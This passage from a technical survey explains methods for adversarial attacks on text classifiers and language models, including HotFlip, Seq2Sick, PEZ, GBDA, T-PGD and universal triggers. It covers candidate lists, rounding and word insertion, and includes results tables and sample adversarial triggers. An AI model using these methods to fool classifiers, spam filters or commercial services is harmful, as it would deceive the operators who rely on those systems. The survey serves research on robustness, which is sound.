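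The penalty has the same form as the error in the Taylor expansion. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most K for each unit of distance, the loss rises by at least g·d − K‖d‖²/2. Rounding a gradient step with h = 1/K therefore selects the word with the largest guaranteed increase. In the toy model K is 1.25, and the rule selects "fair", with a guaranteed increase of almost 0.3 and an actual increase of 0.59. The formula guarantees no increase for "dull" or "awful". In a deep network K may be so large that no replacement has a guaranteed increase, and the rule then keeps the original word.

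The formula also helps explain the "word salad" that Xu and colleagues got from rounding. A single step size sets the penalty at every position, so a penalty low enough to let one important word change may also let dozens of unimportant words change. HotFlip has no distance penalty, but it makes one swap at a time and can stop as soon as the label changes.

### Candidate lists

Without a penalty, the estimate favours distant words because it grows in proportion to ‖d‖. It is also least accurate for these words, and they are the most likely to change the meaning. Most attacks therefore restrict the choice to a list of candidates before scoring them.

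The usual candidate list contains the nearest neighbours of the original word, whereas rounding chooses among the neighbours of the perturbed vector. The two words nearest to "good" are "decent" and "fair". A sign step with ε = 1 moves the vector to (0, 0), where the two nearest words are "dull" and "fair". A longer step moves the rounding candidates further from the original word but leaves the usual list unchanged. If "decent" and "fair" are the only candidates, the first-order estimate selects "fair", and the classifier labels the review negative.

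Ebrahimi and colleagues used strict limits when they applied HotFlip to whole words. They considered them necessary because replacing a word is much more likely to change the meaning than altering a character. A new word had to meet these conditions:

- Its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the original word.
- It was the same part of speech.
- It was not just another form of the original word, and the original was not a stop word.

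They attacked a convolutional network that judged sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). By swapping one or two words, they could create adversarial examples from only 41 (2%) of the test sentences that the network had classified correctly.

Some of the 41 are good examples. One sentence calls "Enigma" "a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and the attack changed "good" to "terrific". Another replaced "nice" with "wonderful" in a scathing review. Both changes made a positive word stronger, which may have outweighed the negative words for the network but would not mislead a reader. The researchers concluded that such examples were too rare to pose much of a threat to word-level models. However, the result depended as much on the limits on substitutions as on the models, and later attacks with looser lists succeeded far more often.

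### Ten neighbours in machine translation

Michel and colleagues measured how much a candidate list weakens an attack. They attacked systems that translate Czech, German and French into English, replacing up to three words per sentence. One version of the attack could use any word in a vocabulary of 40,000, and another only the ten nearest neighbours of each original word. They expected the shorter list to keep the meaning closer to the original and the distances short enough for the estimate to be reliable.

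They scored similarity with chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters on a scale from 0 to 100. A good attack leaves the source sentence similar to the original while greatly lowering the score of the translation. These are the averages over the three source languages for models that read whole words:

| Model | Words allowed | Similarity of source to original | Drop in translation score |
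|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Any | 72.3 | 25.5% |
| LSTM | Ten neighbours | 77.9 | 15.3% |
| Transformer | Any | 71.4 | 25.0% |
| Transformer | Ten neighbours | 76.9 | 19.8% |

The list of nearby words made the source sentences 5 to 6 points more similar to the originals, but the attack lost 40% of its strength against the LSTM and about 21% against the Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Michel and colleagues did not find out why the Transformer was more sensitive to nearby words. They also did not measure the accuracy of the estimate separately, so it is unclear whether the shorter distances improved it.

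They count an attack as successful if it damages the translation more than the source, so the two numbers in its row must add up to more than 100, and none of the four rows reaches that total. Swapping letters inside words did, with a similarity of 84.6 and a drop of 24.2% for the LSTM. But chrF scores misspellings higher than synonyms, because misspellings keep most of the original characters and synonyms may share none.

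In the examples, the neighbours were often poor synonyms anyway. In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unrestricted attack replaced "pourquoi" with "construisant" ("building"). The restricted attack replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"), which is related to asking why but makes no more sense in the sentence. In another sentence, the neighbour of "aussi" was "plsu", a misspelling of "plus".

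### Candidate lists in recent attacks

Many recent attacks are black-box and have access only to the classifier's label, so they choose from a candidate list without using gradients. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes each original word's 50 nearest neighbours as candidates, using counter-fitted vectors. These separate synonyms from antonyms better than ordinary word vectors do, so "better" is less likely to appear as a neighbour of "worst".

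PivotAttack first looks for a small set of words that keeps the model's label from changing. It holds a set of words fixed, changes others at random, and counts how often the label stays the same. If the label nearly always stays the same, the fixed words are probably the ones that matter, and the attack replaces them. The list supplies candidates for each word, and the attack selects the one that keeps the whole sentence most similar to the original. It never estimates which candidate would have the largest effect on the model.

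Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text. Each cell gives the success rate, with the share of words changed in brackets:

| Texts | BERT | Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained for the task | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 9.7% (1.0%) | 3.9% (1.6%) | 16.1% (1.0%) |
| Amazon reviews | 15.5% (2.2%) | 6.5% (2.0%) | 21.8% (1.7%) |
| SST sentences | 30.6% (6.4%) | 29.6% (6.4%) | 52.6% (6.1%) |
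| Short film reviews | 47.5% (5.9%) | 32.1% (6.4%) | 44.1% (6.4%) |
| Yahoo questions | 39.7% (1.9%) | 46.2% (1.2%) | 93.5% (1.1%) |

For texts of average length, these shares amount to one to three words. The 93.5% is less impressive than it looks because Qwen2.5, without training for the task, assigned only 23.7% of the unaltered Yahoo questions to the right one of ten topics, so the attack had few correct answers to change.

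Against a convolutional network on SST, PivotAttack succeeded 46.4% of the time while changing 6.1% of the words. HotFlip succeeded 2% of the time on the same collection against a similar network, even though it had access to the gradients. The two experiments used different test sentences and separately trained networks, but a gap this large suggests that the candidate list matters more than access to gradients. PivotAttack's control experiment also supports this conclusion. When Liang and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen set of words with a random one, success against an LSTM on short film reviews fell only from 50.6% to 46%.

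*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a synonym list alone is often enough to fool a model. The attack first replaces random words with random synonyms of the same part of speech until the label changes. With at most 50 queries per text, this step alone fooled BERT on 90.7% of short film reviews. The attack then looks for versions with fewer and better replacements, and ends with 14.0% of the words changed. The four competing attacks began in the same way and ended with 22% to 31% changed. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, LBA succeeded 97.1% of the time and changed 8.2% of the words. Larger models were harder to fool. Against a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate on Yelp was 50.7%, with 22.3% of the words changed.

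An attack can also reach a high success rate partly by changing the true labels of some texts. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the short reviews that had fooled BERT, it assigned the original label to 66.2% of them, compared with 91.5% of unaltered reviews.

Attackers can avoid most of the queries by working on their own models first. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for synonyms that fool a group of four classifiers, then submits up to ten of the resulting texts to the real target. At least one of the ten fooled BERT for 70.2% of short film reviews and 93.0% of Yelp reviews. On a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, the success rate was 75.3% against Google Cloud's sentiment service and 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud's. The attack limits the distance between the new text and the original to 0.15, but the published results omit the share of words changed.

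Success rates are hard to compare without knowing the share of words changed. All three papers tested an older attack called LeapAttack against BERT on short film reviews. Its success rate was 37.6% in Liang's experiments, 63.1% in Liu's and 90.7% in Guo's, although Guo's team allowed half as many queries as the others. LeapAttack changed 5.0% of the words in Liang's experiments and 23.6% in Guo's.

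Gradients still save queries when they are available. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) compares three attacks, including A2T, which uses gradients to decide which words to replace and takes the replacements from counter-fitted neighbours. Against BERT on short film reviews, A2T needed 18 queries per text and lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 59.8%. The paper's own attack, GAversary, breeds and recombines sets of replacements. It lowered accuracy to 19.5%, but needed 133 queries per text and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 12.0% for A2T.

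According to its description, GAversary builds its list of candidate words differently, by predicting a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side and taking the words nearest to that prediction. But the published replacements look like neighbours of the original words. One changed "figures" to "numerals" in a true story, which the surrounding words should have ruled out. Word vectors of this kind combine all the senses of a word, so the neighbours may belong to the wrong sense. Replacing names and dates causes similar problems. A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news report, and other replacements moved events from Melbourne to different Australian cities. Such changes keep an article's topic, and so its true label, but make the report false.

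Defenders also use candidate lists. *S-GBT* (2026) defines the possible attacks on a text as every combination of replacements in which each new word is among the original's k nearest neighbours and within a set distance of it. It tries to prove that none of them changes the label. There are too many combinations to test one by one, since a 20-word review with 50 candidates for each word has 51²⁰, or about 10³⁴, versions. The proof covers only the words on the list, so an attacker who uses a longer list, or ranks neighbours with different vectors, may still find a replacement that works.

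## Searches that keep the vectors close to words

The rounding attacks convert vectors to real words only after the search ends. Other methods also follow the gradient through the space of vectors, but they use real words during the search. They differ mainly in when the choice of words becomes final.

### Penalties, with rounding at every step

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked models that translate sentences or summarise news. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker picks a keyword at random and alters the source text until that keyword appears in the output. When the researchers adjusted the vectors freely and rounded them once at the end, they failed on all 100 texts they tried. Seq2Sick instead minimises

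L(X + δ) + λ₁ Σ‖δᵢ‖ + λ₂ Σ min ‖xᵢ + δᵢ − w‖

on the condition that every xᵢ + δᵢ is the vector of a real word. Here xᵢ is the original vector at position i, δᵢ is its perturbation, and the minimum is over all words w. The loss L falls as the keyword's score approaches the highest score at some position in the output.

The second term, called group lasso, limits how many words change. Each time the attack applies it, every perturbation gets shorter by the same amount, and any shorter than that amount become zero. If the amount is 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 and one of length 0.08 becomes zero. A penalty on squared length would shrink both by the same percentage, so every word would stay slightly perturbed.

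The third term, gradient regularisation, pulls each vector towards its nearest word. However, the published algorithm also rounds every vector at the end of each step and computes the next gradient from the rounded text, where this distance is already zero. The paper doesn't explain what the term then contributes. (The algorithm as printed also adds the gradient of L, although minimising L requires subtracting it.)

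On news texts averaging 30 words, the attack got one chosen keyword into the summary 99.8% of the time by changing about two words. With three keywords, it succeeded 43.0% of the time and changed about nine words. It did far better than rounding at the end, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from rounding at every step.

The new words were often ungrammatical in context. In a translation example, "A child is splashing in the water" became "A children is unionists in the water". In a summarization example with the target keywords "police" and "arrest", the attack changed "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". The resulting summary was "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The altered text does mention detectives and an arrest, so the summary is less of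 a mistake than it seems. Cheng and colleagues report that a commercial sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of 500 altered texts, but replacing "korea" with "detectives" can ruin the meaning of a news report without changing its sentiment.

### Rounding while keeping an unrounded copy

Rounding at every step erases any step too short to leave the word's cell, so the next step starts again from the same place. Suppose an attacker moves "good" by 0.1 times the gradient of the toy classifier's loss. The vector goes from (1.0, 1.0) to (0.92, 0.96), then rounds back to (1.0, 1.0). Repeating the step gives the same result every time.

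Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solve this by keeping two versions of the vectors. Their method, PEZ, repeats three operations:

1. Round the current vectors P to the nearest words, giving P′.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at P′.
3. Apply that gradient to P, leaving it unrounded.

At the end, PEZ rounds P once more and returns the corresponding words. The idea comes from training networks whose weights can take only a few values. Developers compute the loss with the rounded weights but apply the updates to a precise copy.

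In the toy example, the unrounded copy moves to (0.92, 0.96), then (0.84, 0.92), then (0.76, 0.88). The first two points round to "good", so the gradient stays the same. The third rounds to "fair" because the short steps have added up.

Wen's team did not design PEZ as an attack on classifiers. They used it to find prompts that help a model, such as ten tokens that GPT-2 Large reads before a text it has to classify. The table compares these with a method that rounds at every step without keeping a copy, and with free vectors that never have to become words:

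| Text before the input | SST sentences | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 58.3% | – |
| Rounded at every step, no copy | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 76.9% | 87.8% |
| Free vectors | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

The unrounded copy improved accuracy by 2.6 points on news and by almost nothing on reviews. Real tokens improved accuracy a little over half as much as free vectors did. The final rounding can't have caused this gap, because PEZ measures its loss on real tokens throughout the search. Either no set of ten tokens works as well as the best vectors, or one exists and PEZ did not find it.

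Wen and colleagues found that words transferred to a different system better than free vectors did. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to search for eight tokens that described a picture, then gave the result to an image generator. The similarity between the new picture and the original was 0.697 for PEZ and 0.408 for free vectors, even though the generator and CLIP shared the component that reads the prompt. The free vectors had probably adapted to details of CLIP that didn't matter to the generator. Restricting the search to words can therefore make its results work better in other systems, although it makes them less effective on the model used for the search.

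PEZ's prompts contain real tokens but rarely form sentences. One prompt for judging film reviews was "negative vibeThis immatureollywood MandarinollywoodThis energetic screenplay". The search that produced it penalized improbable text, but with a weight of only 0.003.

### Mixtures of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, put off choosing words until the gradient search is over. Their gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA) gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position. The model receives the average of all the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

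e(π) = Σ πⱼE(j)

where πⱼ is the probability of word j. The attack stores an adjustable score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The original word starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other word with 0. For a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, like BERT's, this gives the original word a starting probability of 84% or 99%.

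The search can now change the text gradually, but a mixture of words, like any other perturbed vector, isn't text. This does little harm in the toy model, because its score is linear and a mixture always scores between its words. Half "good" (0.4) and half "decent" (0.3) scores 0.35. A mixture therefore can't fool the classifier unless at least one of its words would.

Real networks are not linear. Suppose that a different classifier uses the same vectors but computes

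score = 10 × |b − a − 0.25| − 1

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU functions, so even a tiny network can compute this score.

| Input | Vector (a, b) | b − a | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 1.0) | 0 | 1.5 | positive |
| decent | (0.8, 1.3) | 0.5 | 1.5 | positive |
| half of each | (0.9, 1.15) | 0.25 | −1.0 | negative |

Any mixture with between 30% and 70% "decent" fools this classifier, but neither word does so on its own. An attacker who optimised the mixture would appear to have succeeded, but the attack would fail once they replaced the mixture with either word.

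GBDA reduces this problem with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise gⱼ to each score Θⱼ before computing the probabilities:

πⱼ = exp((Θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σ exp((Θᵥ + gᵥ)/T)

The sum runs over all words v, and T is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, the word with the highest noisy score gets nearly all the weight, so each sample is close to a single word. If "good" and "decent" have equal scores, 40% of samples fall in the misleading range at T = 1, but only 4% do at T = 0.1, so the search gains much less from mixtures at the lower temperature. But when one word has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores has almost no effect, so most samples provide little gradient.

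The attack minimises the average, over these samples, of

margin loss + λ₁ × improbability + λ₂ × dissimilarity

The margin loss measures how far the correct class scores above the highest-scoring wrong class, and falls to zero once the model is wrong by a set margin. The second term measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. The last term is based on BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using vectors that a language model computes in context. All three can be calculated for mixtures, so the attacker can follow their combined gradient.

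After 100 gradient steps, GBDA draws actual words from the probabilities and runs the classifier on the resulting text. It repeats this until a text fools the classifier, up to a limit of 100 texts. This check is needed because a mixture of word vectors can fool the classifier even when the drawn words don't.

This lowered BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. Guo and colleagues contrast the result with the 10.6% that BERT-Attack left, but BERT-Attack is a black-box method that takes its replacement words from BERT's own predictions. In a fairer comparison, they computed the probabilities on GPT-2 and then submitted up to 1,000 texts to BERT, using only its labels:

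| Texts | Accuracy without attack | After GBDA (queries) | After BERT-Attack (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.1% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) |

GBDA's advantage is much smaller here, though it needed fewer queries. The query counts exclude the gradient steps on GPT-2, which an attacker can run privately.

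Sampling guarantees real tokens, but they can change when the text is tokenized again. If the sampled tokens are "jui" and "cy", they form "juicy", which the tokenizer may split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues found it made little difference to the attack's success.

More seriously, the sampled words can change the correct answer. In one test, the model had to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first. The first said that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist. The second said "There is no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, and GBDA changed "no" to "varying". The model's answer switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", and a human reader might well change their answer too.

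### Decoding words from a hidden layer

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improves the conversion of vectors back into words instead of keeping the vectors close to words. Rounding doesn't account for whether a new word fits its neighbours. A masked language model such as BERT is trained to fill in missing words, and its last component, the MLM head, scores every vocabulary word using the numbers in a hidden layer. These numbers reflect the surrounding words, so decoding them takes context into account.

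Their attack, textual projected gradient descent (T-PGD), computes its gradients on the attacker's own copy of BERT:

1. Hide one random word in the text, look up the word vectors and add a small random perturbation to them.
2. Run the perturbed vectors through the first layers of BERT, seven for news and ten for SST sentences.
3. Decode the hidden layer into a text with the MLM head.
4. If the text is new and closer to the original than any earlier attempt, submit it to the target model. Stop if it fools the model, is similar enough to the original and contains no antonyms of the original words.
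5. Otherwise, move the perturbation along the gradient and return to step 2.

Like PEZ, T-PGD converts its vectors to words at every step but continues the search from the vectors, so short steps can add up. PEZ computes the gradient at the real words, whereas T-PGD computes it at the perturbed vectors and uses the words only to test the target model.

The search increases L₁ + βL₂, where L₁ is the classifier's loss, L₂ is the error in reconstructing the original text and β is negative. This pushes the classifier towards mistakes while keeping the original text easy to decode. The following results are for attacks on BERT with SST sentences. A separate language model scores similarity, with 1 for identical texts.

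| Attack | Success rate | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 97.0% | 0.92 |
| T-PGD without reconstruction term | 100% | 0.79 |
| T-PGD with random perturbations | 47.5% | 0.79 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 0.81 |
| GBDA | 57.2% | 0.64 |

Random perturbations succeeded almost half the time, so much of T-PGD's success comes from the decoder and repeated attempts. Using the gradient doubled the success rate and produced texts closer to the originals.

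GBDA did much worse here than in its inventors' experiments. SST's short sentences may be harder to attack, but GBDA also succeeded on only 77.7% of news articles, compared with about 91% implied by the accuracies Guo's team reported on the same collection. It's unclear why the results differ.

Yuan and colleagues also asked three people to label 100 original SST sentences and 100 altered ones from each of two attacks. The labellers correctly labelled 92% of the originals, 68% of the T-PGD sentences and 48% of the BERT-Attack sentences. T-PGD did clearly better than BERT-Attack, but about a quarter of its apparent successes may have changed the true label or made it hard to recognise. The average similarity of 0.92 did not reflect this. The decoder favours words that fit the context, but such words can still change the meaning, as in "a dull film".

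### Recent searches with mixtures and rounding

More recent work often uses these methods to find an input that produces a given output, rather than to fool a classifier. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) try to use a language model's next-token probabilities to recover the exact text it was given. This is a strict test of a search because only one combination of tokens counts as correct, whereas many texts may fool a classifier.

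Their method, SODA, optimises a mixture of tokens at each position, as GBDA does, but without random noise. After every step, it takes the token with the most weight at each position, runs the model on those tokens and stops if the output matches. It also multiplies all the scores by 0.9 at every step, which probably keeps the search from settling on a token too early. If it has found no match after 1,500 steps, it restarts from random scores.

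On random sequences of one to ten tokens, SODA recovered 79.5% exactly from a model with 33 million parameters. PEZ recovered 14.1%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the first-order estimate to shortlist single-token swaps and then tests them, recovered 11.8%. The details of SODA's optimisation mattered more than whether it searched through mixtures or free vectors. When Skapars and colleagues removed its other improvements, the search through mixtures recovered 23.4%, about the same as an ordinary search over free vectors (24.6%). Removing only the shrinking of scores cut the full method's recovery to 20.0%.

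SODA recovered every three-token sequence but only 13.6% of ten-token sequences, and none of the ten-token sequences given to a model with three billion parameters. Even a good relaxed search may therefore miss the best text when it has to choose many words together.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) measures more directly how much worse the method works when it is restricted to real tokens. It searches for 20 tokens to add to a prompt so that a model's internal activity matches a target associated with answering in German. When free vectors replaced the tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 96.7% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 93.3%, well above the results with tokens. The paper concludes that the search over tokens limits the method's performance. But with a target twice as strong, Qwen3's rate with free vectors fell to 70%, largely because it produced empty answers.

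Researchers who recover prompts from pictures disagree about whether to round during the search. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses PEZ's updates to find prompts that reveal bias, and keeps the best rounded prompt found during the search because the last one may be worse. *EDITOR* (2025) argues that rounding at every step moves the search away from good solutions. It optimises the vectors without rounding them, then converts them with a model trained to turn such vectors into text, much like T-PGD's decoder. *PromptEvolver* (2026) avoids the conversion by evolving prompts in ordinary language.

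Mixtures can also be useful without being turned back into words. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses them to calculate how sensitive a classifier is around a given text. It needs only the slopes at that point, so it doesn't need GBDA's random sampling. An attacker still has to choose words. GBDA's table of probabilities has a fixed number of positions, so the attack can replace tokens but cannot add or remove them.

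## Removing and inserting words

Most of the attacks described so far replace words one for one, so the text keeps its length. An attacker can also delete or add words. Deleting a word requires no replacement, but it shifts every later word to a new position. To add a word, the attacker has to choose one for a point where the text has no vector to perturb or round.

### Deleting a word and blanking it

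An attack that only changes vectors cannot delete a word. It can at most set the word's vector to zero, which leaves an empty position in the text. Suppose the toy classifier judges longer reviews by averaging the vectors of their adjectives. Its score is linear, so the score of "a good, dull film" is the average of the two adjectives' scores, (0.4 − 3.1)/2 = −1.35. Replacing the vector of "dull" with a zero vector, which scores −2.6, gives (0.4 − 2.6)/2 = −1.1, so the review stays negative. Deleting "dull" leaves "a good film", which scores 0.4 and gets a positive label.

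Deletion also brings the neighbouring words together. Deleting "very" from "not very good" leaves "not good", which a convolutional network may have learned to associate with bad reviews. If the attacker only blanks "very", a gap still separates "not" and "good".

In some networks, even the absolute position of a word matters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) covers attacks on six filters, one of which has a separate set of weights for each of 350 positions. If an attacker deletes the tenth word of an email, this filter multiplies every later word by weights it learned for a different position.

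*Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for both overwriting a word with spaces and deleting it. The classifier reads encyclopedia entries one character at a time and sorts them into 14 classes. It was 95.5% confident that an entry about a "seven-part British television series" belonged to the class "Film". Replacing each letter of "British" with a space lowered its confidence to 68.6%, and deleting the word lowered it to 60.5%. Liang and colleagues used spaces to measure a word's importance because deletion also disturbs the structure of the text. Their measurement may therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of actually deleting the word.

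### Choosing a word to insert

An attacker can turn insertion into substitution by first inserting a placeholder token and then replacing it with a real word. *CGMH* (2018) describes this approach in a method for generating sentences.

Gradients are less useful here than for substitution. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, point out that an attacker can insert a random word and compute the gradient at its vector, but this isn't the gradient of the insertion itself. In the toy model, adding the placeholder "decent" to "a good film" lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.35. The gradient at the placeholder then correctly predicts that replacing "decent" with "fair" will lower the score by another 0.5, to −0.15. It gives no information about the first change, which could be larger than the second if the placeholder is poorly chosen.

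The problem matters less when the attacker intends to insert something anyway and only has to find the best words. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, looked for three words that change a classifier's label when placed in front of any film review. They compared several ways of choosing the words. One takes a small step along the gradient, averaged over many reviews, and rounds to the nearest word. Another uses the gradient to estimate the effect of each word, as HotFlip does. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with the words in place:

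| Choice of words | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No words added | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Gradient step and rounding | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Frequent words from the opposite class | 38.1% | 44.2% |
| Random words, keeping the most harmful | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient estimate | 8.6% | 9.3% |

On positive reviews, rounding did worse than taking frequent words from negative reviews. Rounding produced "not its forefront", while the gradient estimate produced "sucks lifeless lifeless". Rounding may have done worse partly because the step was small. Random search, which runs the classifier on each attempt, did almost as well as the gradient estimate on positive reviews, so the gradient helped but was not essential.

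To make the triggers more natural, Arockiaraj and colleagues restricted them to common part-of-speech patterns and penalised improbable phrases. The resulting triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", lowered accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. They are easier to read than "sucks lifeless lifeless", but a person could reasonably expect a review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" to be negative.

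Attackers can also use a language model to generate words that fit the context. *AdvExpander* (2020) only inserts words. It uses a neural network to generate modifiers for phrases already in the text, and searches for modifiers that fool the classifier. Because it generates only the modifiers, it is less likely to introduce grammatical mistakes than a system that rewrites the whole sentence.

### Character edits as chains of swaps

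HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses a single gradient to estimate how much inserting or deleting a character would increase the loss. Their classifier gives each word a fixed number of character slots and fills the unused ones with padding. Deleting the "o" from "actor" changes the fourth slot from "o" to "r" and the fifth from "r" to padding, so the deletion is equivalent to two swaps. Inserting an exclamation mark to turn "past" into "pas!t" also takes two swaps. HotFlip adds up the estimated increases in loss for the swaps that make up each edit.

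A longer chain could get a higher total just because it changes more slots. HotFlip corrects for this by dividing the total by the length of the vector that represents the edit. Each swap contributes one −1 and one +1, so the vector for a chain of N swaps has length √(2N). HotFlip therefore divides the total by 1.41 for one swap and by 3.74 for seven.

When the attack could use all three edits on news articles, about 80% of its edits were swaps, and character deletions were twice as common as insertions. Insertions and deletions took longer to compute than swaps, by a factor equal to the maximum number of characters in a word, so Ebrahimi and colleagues left them out when they trained classifiers on attacked texts.

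The chain of swaps stops at the end of the word when a character is removed or inserted, but would continue to the end of the text for a whole word. Deleting the tenth word of a 70-word review would change 61 positions, mostly replacing words with unrelated ones. The first-order estimate is least reliable for such large changes, and the errors could add up. A convolutional network detects short sequences wherever they occur, so its output may hardly change after the shift, but the 61 estimates would not necessarily cancel out. HotFlip's attack on whole words uses only swaps.

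### Inserting, altering and removing phrases

Liang and colleagues used gradients to find which phrases mattered, then made the edits largely by hand. They first tried the fast gradient sign method on the characters of an entry about a Suzuki motorcycle. The classifier's prediction changed to "Company", but the text became an unreadable string of letters. Changing only the characters with the largest gradients produced words like "purboce" and "matorcycle".

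They then used the gradient to decide what to insert and where to edit. For each training text, they selected the 50 characters with the largest gradients. A word with at least three of these characters counted as "hot", and neighbouring hot words formed a hot phrase. For insertions, they used the hot phrases that occurred most often in a class. For the class "Building", these included "historic", "church" and "located". The hot phrases in the text under attack marked the places to edit.

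A single insertion could change the classifier's answer. Adding "historic" before "principal stock exchange of Uganda" changed it from "Company", with 99.7% confidence, to "Building", with 88.6%. When an attack needed several phrases, Liang and colleagues hid them in an extra piece of information, which was either a fact from the internet, such as the founding date of a record company, or invented. In an entry about a light aircraft, they claimed that it had appeared in "an American romantic movie directed by Cameron Crowe", and the classifier labelled the entry "Film". The entry is still clearly about an aircraft, so its true label hasn't changed, but it now contains a false claim.

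The researchers altered words using common misspellings and similar-looking characters. Changing "film" to "flim" moved the model's label for one entry from "Film" to "Company" with 99.0% confidence. They removed only inessential words, mainly adjectives and adverbs, which made removal the weakest of the three edits in most of their examples. When they deleted "British", the model still labeled the television series a "Film".

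Combining edits could change a classifier's answer even when no single edit did. For example, in an entry about three historic roads in Boston, removing "historic" lowered the classifier's confidence in "Building" by 27.3 percentage points, inserting a sentence about an exhibition of Navy aircraft lowered it by 17.5 points, and changing a letter in "Castle" lowered it by 10.1 points. All three edits together made the classifier 95.7% confident that the roads were a "Means of Transportation".

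Liang and colleagues report 26 successful attacks, with an average of 2.5 insertions, 1.0 alterations and 0.6 removals each. Insertion alone was enough in six cases, alteration alone in one and removal alone in one. The other 18 combined at least two types of edit. These counts suggest that insertion contributed most to the attacks' success, but 13 of the attacks started from the same text, and a person chose the edits. Each attack took about 15 minutes. The 26 cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

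Readers rarely noticed the changes. The researchers gave 23 students 20 texts each, and the students knew that some might contain changes. They chose the correct class for 94.2% of the original texts and 94.8% of the altered ones. They marked 240 places as suspicious, but only 12 of these matched any of the 594 real changes. These results are better evidence that the true labels survived than is available for most automatic attacks. They are partly due to the choice of task, because an encyclopedia entry repeats its subject many times and a reader can easily identify it despite an odd word or an invented fact.

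### Contribution scores

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, automated the three edits. (A short conference version followed as *Generating Adversarial Text Samples* (2018).) Their attack begins by giving each word a contribution score, which measures how much it supports the classifier's current label. Let s be the text, y its label, and s∖w the text without the word w. The score is

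C(w, y) = p(y | s) − p(y | s∖w), if the label stays the same without w

C(w, y) = p(y | s) + p(y′ | s∖w), if the label changes to y′

where p is the probability that the classifier assigns. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a review is positive. If deleting "nice" lowers this to 70%, "nice" has a score of 0.2. If deleting "excellent" lowers it to 40%, the label changes to negative with a probability of 60%, and "excellent" scores 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. With two classes, the first formula never gives more than 0.5 and the second never less than 1. Any word whose removal changes the label therefore ranks above every word whose removal does not.

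The exact score requires one run of the classifier for each word, which is slow for long reviews. Samanta and Mehta therefore approximate it with the gradient of the loss J:

C(w, y) = −∇J, taken with respect to w

They present this as an application of the fast gradient sign method, but it uses only the gradient and does not take a step to produce a perturbed vector.

For a model that uses word vectors, this gradient has many coordinates for each word, and the paper doesn't explain how to reduce them to one number for the ranking. The experiments, however, used word counts as input features, so the gradient has only one coordinate for each word. Deleting one occurrence lowers that word's count by 1, so the first-order estimate of the increase in loss is −∇J. A classifier that receives only counts also ignores word order, so a deletion would not shift the other words.

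With word vectors, the closest equivalent is the negative of the one-hot slope, which is 1.20 for "good" in the toy model. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the vector were set to zero, which is different from deleting the word. Setting the vector to zero actually raises the loss by 2.16, from 0.51 to 2.67.

### Synonyms, typos and genre words

Samanta and Mehta build a candidate list for each word from three sources, including synonyms and typing errors that happen to be real words. For "good", the synonyms include "nice" and "decent", and the typing errors include "god" and "goods", which a spellchecker would not flag.

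The third source takes advantage of a classifier that ignores a film's genre. "Hilarious" is praise for a comedy but probably not for a horror film. The attack counts how often words occur in positive and negative reviews, both overall and within each genre. It then looks for words that are typical of the text's own class within its genre but typical of the opposite class overall:

genre words = δ(opposite class, all genres) ∩ δ(own class, same genre)

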